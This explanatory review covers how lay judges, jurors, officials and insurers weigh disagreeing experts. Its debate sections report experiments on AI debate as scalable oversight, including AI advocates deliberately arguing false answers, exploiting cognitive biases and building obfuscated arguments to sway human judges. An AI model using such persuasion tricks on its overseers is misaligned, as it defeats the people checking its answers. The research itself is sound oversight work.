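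Ord and his co-authors admit that we have very little idea of that probability. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand in the example above, the total would hardly change from the report's figure. Their argument can't supply a new estimate unless someone can say how plausible the disaster was before anyone argued it was safe to proceed. But it does show that some stated probabilities are too small to believe, because no human argument is that reliable. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when speaking about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, which opponents also tried to stop in court.

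Critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. *Probing the Improbable* replies that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. The paper also applies its argument to itself. Even if there were a 90% chance that its reasoning was wrong and readers should accept the one-in-a-billion estimate, the remaining 10% would raise the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

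A decision-maker can reduce the problem by asking for a second argument that would still hold if the first failed. The 2008 safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three such arguments in sequence. For ordinary decisions, she can ignore very small corrections. The regulator's threshold is 2%, so she would make the same decision whether a risk is one in a billion or one in a million.

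### What the numbers are worth

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reviews research from several fields to see when expert estimates of accident risk are valid. It concludes that expert opinion plausibly deserves special weight only on local causal mechanisms that the expert understands well. An engineer who knows how a loaded beam behaves can calculate whether it will hold. Climate scientists can estimate how much a given rate of emissions will warm the planet, but predicting how governments will respond is a very different task.

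Experts on rare disasters have too few past cases to learn from, and they seldom find out whether their estimates were right. Some standards for safety-critical systems require failure rates so low that no one could demonstrate that a system meets them. Rae and Alexander find that in these conditions experts tend to give narrower ranges than laypeople without being more accurate.

Experts did understand the mechanism in the case of the space shuttle. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

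Rae and Alexander recommend combining estimates, and they think a simple average is enough. If the truth lies between two estimates, their average will have a smaller error than you would expect from picking one at random. Suppose the true chance of the regulator's accident is 3%. The camps' estimates are off by 7 and 2.9 percentage points, an average error of almost 5, but the average of their estimates is off by about 2. If the truth lies outside the range, averaging does no worse than picking at random. The same reasoning works for the geometric mean if the regulator measures errors on a logarithmic scale, so she can't use it to choose between the two averages.

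Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more complicated methods of combining expert opinions improve accuracy. An earlier review found more than thirty papers on shipping accidents that combined expert opinions in elaborate networks of probabilities, but none showed that this made the estimates more accurate. Specialists still disagree about whether to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. When experts strongly disagree, Rae and Alexander say, non-experts should not be confident even in the combined figure. They would prefer experts to describe the sources of danger, the safeguards and the quality of the evidence rather than produce a number that looks objective. Such a description would help a board choose between safeguards, but the board would still have to judge whether the risk was above its threshold.

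### Values inside the estimate

The threshold rule assumes that experts supply the probability and the decision-maker judges how bad the harm would be. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid making some judgments about harm themselves. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

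Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A scientist can't know every use of her result. The same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a mistake would be worse if it went to children.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that reporting a probability of 10% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 10%. The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in 2000, pointing out that scientists make choices that affect their results before they have any probability to report. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, for example, pathologists had to decide whether borderline tissue samples showed tumours. Calling more of these samples tumours made dioxin look more dangerous.

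A 1983 report by the US National Research Council listed many such choices in risk assessment, including how to extrapolate from small populations to larger ones. It called them "inference options" and said that policy considerations affect some of them. In *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts*, Shrader-Frechette (1995) argues that these options are value judgments and that the public should have a say in them. She also describes the US Department of Energy's 1992 evaluation of Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site. Scientists had to find the site suitable or unsuitable, and it counted as suitable if they could not show that it was unsuitable. They could not answer "no decision", even though peer reviewers warned that no standard statistical method could quantify much of the uncertainty about future earthquakes and volcanoes.

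Jeffrey's division of labour is still a useful aim, because a decision-maker who doesn't know about these choices may count the same caution twice. If an expert reached 10% by resolving every doubt in favour of safety, and the regulator then lowers her threshold to be careful, she will require more protection than she intended. She can ask each camp how its figure would change under different main assumptions. According to Shrader-Frechette, even the best risk estimates often vary by a factor of a hundred, as the two camps' estimates do. If one assumption accounts for most of that gap, the regulator can consider it directly.

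### Departing from the majority

An agency that acts on a minority's estimate may have to defend its decision in court. In *The Parliament of the Experts* (2009), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued that on questions of fact, causation and prediction, an expert panel's vote is likely to be more accurate on average than the agency head's judgment. He concluded that the agency should follow a clear majority unless it has a valid second-order reason, which is a reason to doubt the experts themselves, such as evidence that they share a bias or have copied each other. The agency head's own reading of the studies does not count as a second-order reason.

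If nine experts are each right 65% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 83% of the time. An agency head who is right 75% of the time is more accurate than any one of them, but would still do better to follow their vote.

Accepting the majority's view of the facts doesn't always settle what to do. Suppose five of the nine experts say 0.1% and four say 10%. Most put the risk below the regulator's 2% threshold, but the average estimate is 4.5%, so she should buy the safeguard. She can agree that the majority is more likely to be right and still insure against its being wrong. The median, or middle estimate, would be 0.1%, and *Collective intelligence through aggregation* notes that medians resist outliers. That is an advantage if the four are unreliable, but not if they have noticed something the others missed.

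### Precautions that carry their own risks

The precautionary principle is that governments should not wait for proof of harm before acting. The version adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The case for the principle is strongest when the damage would be permanent, because a government can usually reverse a measure it took too early but cannot repair the damage if it acts too late.

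Price makes a similar case with the slogan "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. This follows from the threshold rule, since C/L falls as L rises. He concludes that people who dismiss a catastrophic risk need a much stronger argument than people who raise one. One objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry when the probabilities are tiny, but he says it doesn't apply to AI, where experts' estimates are far from tiny.

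The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed a different objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepted weak versions of the principle, which say only that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction. But he argued that a strong version, which forbids any step that might cause serious harm, would forbid precautions too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that demands more tests of a new drug may leave patients to die waiting for it. Sunstein said people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some of these risks and overlook others.

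The regulator can account for his objection by including the precaution's own risks in its cost. If her £1 million safeguard also carried a 10% chance of a £20 million fire, its expected cost would be £3 million and her threshold would rise to 6%. She should then refuse the safeguard even if she used the plain average of 5%. Sunstein allowed special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, but he wanted governments to count the costs of those precautions too.

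To make this calculation, the regulator needs an estimate of the risk of the fire as well as the accident. Both camps may be unable to estimate the fire risk, because people who have spent their careers studying the accident may know nothing about the safeguard.

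## Experiments with jurors and other lay judges

Much of the evidence about what non-experts rely on when they judge claims comes from psychologists' experiments with mock jurors, who read or watch a trial and say how they would decide it. More recently, AI researchers have run experiments in which two advocates argue to a listener over a question with a known answer, so the researchers can count how often the listener gets it right.

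### Credentials

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) studied when jurors rely on a witness's credentials. They recruited 54 people around Princeton, New Jersey, and showed them an hour-long video of an invented lawsuit. A man with cancer was suing a company over his exposure at work to PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The company admitted the exposure and disputed only whether it had caused his illness. A biochemist testified for the man and an epidemiologist for the company.

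The company's expert was always eminent and hard to follow. The biochemist had either a very prestigious record or a more modest one. He either said plainly that PCBs had caused liver disease in rats, mice and monkeys, or used jargon such as "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology checked that the two versions contained the same information.

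Jurors relied mainly on what the biochemist said when he spoke plainly, and his credentials had little effect. When he used jargon, they found him more persuasive if he had the more prestigious credentials. Only 12 to 16 people saw each version, and there was no cross-examination or discussion among jurors. But the result is consistent with earlier laboratory work on persuasion, in which people sided with the apparent expert when they could not understand the message.

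The jurors may not have been making a mistake. Goldman counts credentials as evidence, and a juror who can't understand the testimony has little else to use. But witnesses choose their own vocabulary, so an eminent witness with a weak argument may have a reason to be obscure. Credentials can also be a poor guide to knowledge. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, a paper on whether mock jurors notice such differences, cites research showing that experience does not necessarily make experts more accurate.

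### Confidence

People find confident witnesses more credible, at least until they learn that those witnesses have made a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with college students. In one, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one hesitantly. They first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant one more credible.

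The researchers' explanation is that listeners care about calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Without other information, listeners assume that a confident person has grounds for confidence. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney tested this in two more experiments with opposing witnesses to an accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People preferred the witness who had good reason for his belief, even if it turned out to be false.

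Participants in those experiments learned of the witnesses' errors because someone pointed them out. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun examined what happens when nobody does. People who could see how accurate their advisers had been rated the confident but inaccurate ones poorly. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's record, even though they needed that record most.

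*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations with AI systems. Over several exchanges, people learned how far to trust an assistant only if they were told the correct answers afterwards. No one can supply the correct answer about a disaster that has never happened, so a committee hearing evidence on one is like Sah's second group, and should expect the more confident witness to have an advantage he may not deserve.

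### Welcome conclusions and unwelcome ones

How people judge an expert depends on the listeners themselves as well as on the expert's credentials and confidence. For *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed about 1,500 American adults descriptions of fictional scientists with excellent credentials. Each scientist had written about climate change, nuclear waste or laws on carrying concealed handguns. Some participants read an extract in which the scientist called the risk high, and others read one in which the same scientist called it low.

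People were readier to count a scientist as an expert when his conclusion suited their outlook. Participants who valued individual freedom and traditional hierarchy tended to accept the scientist who played down climate change and doubt the one who warned about it, while those with egalitarian and communal values did the reverse. This makes counting experts even less reliable than Goldman feared, because two people who honestly count the scientists on each side will get different totals if each leaves out some who disagree with them.

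All three topics in Kahan's experiment were already political in the United States. People may judge experts on a new danger more evenly while it isn't political, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

Listeners must also decide why the experts disagree. In *Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement* (2017), Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues studied whether people attribute such disagreement to bias and incompetence among the experts or to the complexity and randomness of the world. The explanation a decision-maker accepts affects what she should do next. If she thinks one camp is biased, it makes sense to find out which and discount it. If she thinks the subject is too uncertain, she should keep both estimates and plan for either to be right.

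### Spotting a flawed study

Some researchers test whether jurors notice a deliberate flaw in a study. Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez did this in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009). Their 248 participants, all eligible for jury service, read about a child abuse trial in which a defence expert described his own study of witness memory. The study was either sound or had one of three flaws: it had no comparison group, a second difference between the groups could explain the result, or the person running it could have influenced the outcome. Participants rated the sound study above the one with no comparison group, but not above the other two.

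Courts rely on the opposing side to expose such faults. In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), Lora Levett and Kovera varied the quality of a defence expert's study and whether the prosecution called its own expert. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at telling good research from bad, even when he explained what was wrong with the first expert's methods.

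Suppose jurors would accept 70% of sound studies and 70% of flawed ones, but only 50% of each after hearing opposing experts. They now reject more flawed studies only because they reject more studies of every kind, and that added doubt might help a company that wants to delay regulation.

Cross-examination has done better in at least one experiment, in which Jacqueline Austin and Kovera reported in 2015 that it could teach jurors to notice a missing comparison group. *Making Science Clear in Court*, a researcher's review for the Association for Psychological Science, concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws. Real jurors can also help each other during group deliberation, which Hans includes in *Juries Judging Science*, her review of how well juries handle scientific evidence. Many mock-juror studies, including Cooper's, leave deliberation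 out.

### What moves people and what is true

Most of these experiments show what changes people's minds, not whether the change brings them closer to the truth. Cooper and colleagues could not say which of their jurors reached the right verdict, because the man with cancer and the cause of his illness were both fictional. Following the better-qualified witness brings jurors closer to the truth only when he is right. Experiments with planted flaws test this better because the researchers know which study deserves more trust, though a badly designed study can still reach a true conclusion.

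To measure accuracy, a researcher needs a dispute with an answer that the listeners can't look up. AI researchers needed such disputes to test a way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two such systems argue for opposite answers while a person decided which had won. The plan assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Experiments on it are the closest thing to a laboratory version of Goldman's novice/two-expert problem. Researchers call the person who decides the judge, though these judges had no connection with a court.

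### Two advocates and a hidden story

The first results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that quotations from a story helped judges answer questions about it, but that adding arguments did not help further. Writers who had read a story of about 5,000 words argued for either the right answer to a question or a wrong one, and picked short quotations in support. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, far too little time to read it. On the roughly half of questions where the wrong answer was most tempting, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the quotations added, and 72% with the quotations and the arguments.

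The arguments may have failed because neither writer replied to the other. Parrish and colleagues' *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals and gave 16 carefully chosen judges up to five minutes. The judges were right 75% of the time without arguments and 72% of the time with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance.

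Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made two large changes. They hid the story from the judge completely, and most of their debaters came from New York University's debating team. A session went like this:

1. The researchers took a hard question about a science-fiction story, with the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The judge could not know the answer already, because the story was fiction.
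2. Both debaters read the story, and each had to defend one of the answers. One of them was therefore always arguing for something false.
3. They wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each turn could include up to 250 characters quoted from the story, which the software marked as genuine.
4. After each round, the judge could question the debaters and had to say how probable each answer was. She then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue.

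For comparison, the researchers ran sessions called consultancies, in which the judge questioned a single adviser who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The adviser could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so the judge received as much text as in a debate.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Guessing would have given 50%, and the researchers estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% because some questions were faulty. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. In consultancies, advisers defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they never got the decisive evidence out of the adviser, whereas in a debate an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

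The judges' probabilities were less impressive than their accuracy. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who was 90% sure lost 0.15 points if she was right and 3.3 if she was wrong, before any deduction for extra rounds. Answering "50%" and stopping at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies, so judges with one adviser would have scored better on average by answering "50%" at once. They often chose the right answer, but they were too confident when they chose the wrong one. This matters to the regulator in the previous section, who needs a probability to compare with her threshold.

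In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Trained human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy.

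Khan and colleagues also made the AI advocates more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping those most likely to convince a judge. AI judges reached more right answers when the debaters were more persuasive, but fewer when a lone adviser was more persuasive. If the same is true of people, a persuasive engineer is more likely to mislead a board that hears from no one else than one that also hears from an equally persuasive opponent.

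It is hard to know how much of the benefit came from the arguing. Parrish's judges saw the quotations with or without the arguments, and the arguments did not help. Michael's experiment had no group that saw only the quotations. Two opponents who each choose the most damaging passages might help a judge a good deal without explaining them. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where advocates can offer verified evidence, because otherwise the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

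### Judges who already have an opinion

Legislators usually have a view before they hear the arguments, unlike people judging claims about a story hidden from them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, before and after hearing from AI advocates that could cite sources.

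Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debates and fell from 61% to 60% after sessions with one adviser. The adviser did the most harm to people with mainstream beliefs. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 40% still had the right answer at the end. Sceptics were slightly more accurate after debates than after sessions with one adviser, but the difference could have been chance.

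Rahman's judges were overconfident too. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. After consultancies, where they heard from a single adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than always saying 50%.

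Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger study, with 507 people, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They chose little-known scientific and technological subjects and balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Judges who then read a debate between two AI advocates improved from 41% to 58%, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51% to 49%.

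Debate corrected many errors, but 58% isn't far above a coin toss. That part of the experiment had only about 90 judges, so the margin could be luck. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having specialists check them.

Carro and colleagues got better results when they pooled several judges' answers after the debates and gave more weight to the confident ones. The pooled answers were right 65% of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before small groups met for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator and 62% afterward. Juries usually deliberate for longer, but the result suggests that a committee should record its members' separate views before they discuss the evidence.

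The main results with human judges are:

| Experiment | What the judge could see | Comparison | After hearing both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Story for 90 seconds | 73% with quotations only | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Story for up to five minutes | 75% with quotations only | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations from a hidden story | 74% with one adviser | 84% |
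| Khan and colleagues | Quotations from a hidden story | 78% with one adviser | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments citing sources on Covid-19 | 60% with one adviser | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments about science and technology | 49% with one adviser | 58% |

The accuracy figures come from different questions and different people, so they can't be ranked against each other. But accuracy was close to ten percentage points higher with two advocates than with one in all four experiments that compared them.

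People can make mistakes with a single adviser's help even when the adviser isn't trying to mislead them. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who answered difficult factual questions with an AI model's help did worse than the model did alone. They could ignore its advice, and evidently ignored too much of it when it was good.

### Tricks of presentation

The debaters in these experiments were trying to win, but nobody had told them to exploit particular weaknesses in human judgment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave AI debaters that instruction in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. The AIs argued over who was guilty in four detective stories, and neither side could invent facts. In most debates, one side also used a trick: it pushed its own framing early, relied on logical fallacies, used professional-sounding jargon, or padded its case. The side using the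 trick was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

Among 369 people, each judging one debate, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them. That shift is almost as large as the advantage of having a second advocate. The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked. The researchers had discarded any trick that failed to sway at least one of six AI models, so clumsier tricks would probably have had less effect.

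Only 30% of people noticed which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who said afterwards that they had concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who explained their decisions. That doesn't prove that telling judges to look at physical evidence would help, because careful people may do so anyway.

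Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the correct side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the second pair may just have been harder. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the second speaker had the advantage. Liu's two figures imply that the judges were right only about half the time overall, even though both advocates had stuck to the facts.

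### When the judge is also a machine

Researchers have run many more debates with AI judges, which are cheap, and the results help to explain when hearing two sides is useful. When Carro and colleagues tried several models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that might have been due to chance. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate did not reliably beat answering directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

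*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for debate to help a weak judge on logic and programming problems. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of accepting them on the critic's word. When both conditions held, one independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement. A parliamentary committee that can't check a critic's claims does not meet the second condition, however good its witnesses are.

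The weakest judges may do better when advocates try to agree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. This beat debate by 6.3 percentage points on average for the weakest AI judges, but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones, which could learn from the opposing arguments. Nobody has yet shown the same difference between weaker and stronger human judges.

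AI judges can also outperform people. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of different types of people, and these judges reached 78.5% accuracy on the Covid-19 claims, compared with 70% for humans. But in a panel of AI judges, a wrong majority can sway a judge who is right. In Carro's panels of identical models, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer was corrected. Panels of different models showed the opposite tendency.

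### From a quiz to a new danger

The hidden-story experiments work because both debaters have read the story and the answer is in it. In a dispute over an unprecedented risk, no expert has seen the outcome. Some parts of such a dispute do resemble the experiments. An opponent could have quoted from the test reports that Yampolskiy described to the Joint Committee, but there was no such text to quote on his claims about future systems.

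Researchers can't tell whether a debate's judge was right when nobody knows the answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions with no agreed answer, so it could measure only which debater was persuasive. Experiments on unprecedented risks would have the same limit as the mock-juror studies.

Real experts are also mostly sincere. In the quiz, one debater knows he is defending a false answer, and Michael and colleagues found that judges usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. Two honest specialists give a judge no such clue. They may also both be wrong, whereas one of the two answers in the quiz is always correct.

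*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes another difficulty with long technical arguments. A dishonest debater can easily build a complicated argument whose flaw an honest opponent could find only with an impossible amount of computation. The paper presents a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain mathematical assumptions. In a committee room, an honest expert might be sure that a thirty-step safety analysis was wrong somewhere but run out of time before finding the faulty step.

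Even the accuracy of the best experiments might be too low for a decision about a grave risk. The regulator in the previous section should buy her £1 million safeguard if she gives the more worried camp at least a 19% chance of being right. Suppose she begins with no preference, hears the two camps debate and decides that the less worried camp has won. If people judging such debates are right 84% of the time, as in Michael's experiment, the more worried camp still has a 16% chance of being right, which is just low enough to justify not buying the safeguard. If they are right 70% of the time, as with the Covid-19 claims, that chance is 30%, and she should buy the safeguard whichever camp wins.

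## Studies of working judges, officials and insurers

Few mock jurors or debate judges have had to choose between experts as part of their jobs. Judges, legislators, regulators and insurers do this repeatedly, and some have training that might help. But most studies of these professionals still use invented cases, and those who take part may not be typical of their colleagues.

### Judges and scientific method

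In 1993 the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it, and many states followed. The factors judges were to consider included falsifiability (whether a test could show the expert's theory to be false) and error rate (how often the expert's method gives wrong answers). Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues interviewed 400 state court judges by telephone for *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001). They chose the judges at random from separate groups, in proportion to each group's size, so their results should describe state judges better than a survey of volunteers would.

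The 400 judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% (about 20) showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% (about 16) of error rates. However, a judge who can't explain falsifiability to an interviewer may still use the idea, for example by noticing that a witness's theory fits any result.

Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, gave trial judges in Florida a description of an expert's psychological research, varying whether the study was sound and whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it. Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither the soundness of the study nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal affected that figure.

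Like the mock jurors who became more sceptical of all research after hearing an opposing expert, these judges were strict but did not distinguish good research from bad. However, because so few judges admitted anything, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of research quality on their decisions.

Judges with scientific training rated the sound study more favorably than untrained judges did. Untrained judges rated a study with a confound, meaning a second difference between the groups, more favorably than trained judges did. Mock jurors in McAuliff's later experiment also missed this kind of flaw. The judges had not received their training at random, so those who had it may have been more interested in science to begin with. Still, legal experience alone did not teach the untrained judges to spot the confound.

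### Politics inside and outside the courtroom

Members of the public tend to recognise a scientist as an expert when his conclusion fits their outlook. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested whether judges' training protects them from this kind of bias. They recruited 253 state judges, about 200 at judicial conferences and the rest through two online courses. They compared the judges with 800 adults chosen to represent the US public, and with lawyers and law students.

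All participants decided two invented cases in which the wording of a law was unclear. In one, the defendants had left large refillable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, and participants had to decide whether this broke a ban on depositing "junk" or "debris". The defendants' motive, which had no bearing on what counts as debris, varied between participants. Half read that the defendants were helping migrants who were crossing the border illegally, and half read that they were building a fence to keep migrants out.

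Among members of the public who valued individual freedom and traditional hierarchy, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the fence builders. Among those with egalitarian and communal values, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the fence builders. Most judges found no violation in either version, whatever their values.

Across both cases, members of the public were 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that suited their values. The figure for judges was minus 5 points, with a margin of error of 12 points, so there was no sign of bias. The researchers calculated that their results were twenty times more probable if judges had no bias than if they had a 10-point bias. But the results were only about three times more probable with no bias than with a 5-point bias, so a small bias is still possible.

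The same judges then rated how serious various risks were, including global warming, nuclear power and the legalisation of marijuana. They divided along the same lines as the public, and neither legal practice nor experience as a judge detectably reduced the division.

Kahan and colleagues explain the difference using the political scientist Howard Margolis's account of professional judgment. Years of practice teach professionals to recognise which features of a case matter, so an experienced lawyer sees a familiar problem about the meaning of a word where other people see a dispute about immigration. General skill at careful reasoning would not have the same effect. Judges score better than most people on a standard test of that skill, but other studies have found that high scorers are more divided over issues such as climate change.

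Whether to admit an expert is a legal question about science, so it falls between the two tasks. Kahan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci, in which law students and judges ruled on whether to admit evidence about the death penalty's effect on crime. The students' rulings followed their politics but the judges' did not, although the design left some doubt about how to interpret this. Judges may therefore be fairly even-handed about which experts a jury hears and still be partisan about the danger itself. However, the risk ratings are weak evidence of what judges would do at work, because the judges saw no testimony and were not asked to give reasons.

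### What officials do with expert findings

Politicians have partisan careers and no equivalent of legal training. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) used paired surveys to compare the factual beliefs of US government officials with those of the public. Officials were consistently better informed, but Republican and Democratic officials disagreed about facts as much as Republicans and Democrats in the public did.

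The same political scientist, Nathan Lee, also tested whether expert evidence changes officials' minds. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021), he surveyed local and state policymakers across the country and showed them established expert findings on rent control, needle exchanges and genetically modified crops. Some findings were awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats. Lee compared officials who had seen a finding with those who had not, and compared the same officials' answers before and after seeing one. Officials' beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence even when it was unwelcome.

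Officials can respond to evidence yet remain polarised. Suppose one official thinks a policy has a 30% chance of working and another thinks it has a 70% chance. If good evidence raises both estimates by ten points, the officials are better informed but still forty points apart.

Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis and got almost the same results. This confirms his calculations but doesn't test whether a new group of officials would respond the same way. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a newer experiment in which strong evidence did shift the attitudes of local officials across the United States.

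The officials in Lee's experiment had an easier task than a committee hearing rival experts, because he told them what experts had established. His experiment is good evidence that officials will defer when specialists agree. When specialists disagree, officials can move towards either of two sets of findings, and their politics may have more influence on which one they choose. The officials also faced no consequences for changing their answers, since they were only responding to a survey.

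Legislators' public actions are a harder test. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) describes a field experiment in which Adam Zelizer briefed state legislators on pending bills. The legislators he briefed co-sponsored more of those bills, and so did their officemates. Similarly, Christian Fong found that when legislators joined a new committee mid-term, their usual allies began voting with them more often on that committee's subject.

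A legislator with hundreds of bills to consider is probably wise to follow a colleague who has studied the one at hand. But a vote of sixty to forty may then reflect the judgment of only a few people, just as Goldman's guru and his disciples count as one opinion. For a bill on a technical risk, the result could depend on which expert those few members happened to trust.

### How insurers price disagreement

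Insurers have to turn conflicting estimates into a price. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 people at US insurance companies what they would charge to cover a house against fire, flood or hurricane. Trade associations had told their members about the online survey, so the researchers could not calculate the response rate. About two-thirds of the 80 were actuaries, and a third had been in their jobs for less than two years.

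Any damage would lead to a claim of $100,000, and two risk-modelling firms had estimated how likely damage was. In one version of the task, both firms put the annual chance at 1%. In another, they agreed only that it was between 0.5% and 2%. In a third, both firms were confident, but one said 0.5% and the other said 2%. The insurers gave the lowest premium they would charge for a year's cover, excluding administrative costs.

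The average premium (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high quotes) was $1,281 when the firms agreed on 1%, $1,596 when they agreed on the range and $1,668 when they disagreed. Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers are averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probability itself, and charge 25% to 30% extra for it.

Some of that extra charge may come from the choice of midpoint. The researchers used 1%, the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, but the plain average is 1.25%. An insurer who used the plain average would charge 25% more even with no aversion to risk or ambiguity. The researchers did check their result against the plain average, but they put the expected loss at $1,125 instead of $1,250 (1.25% of $100,000), so their check removed only half the difference.

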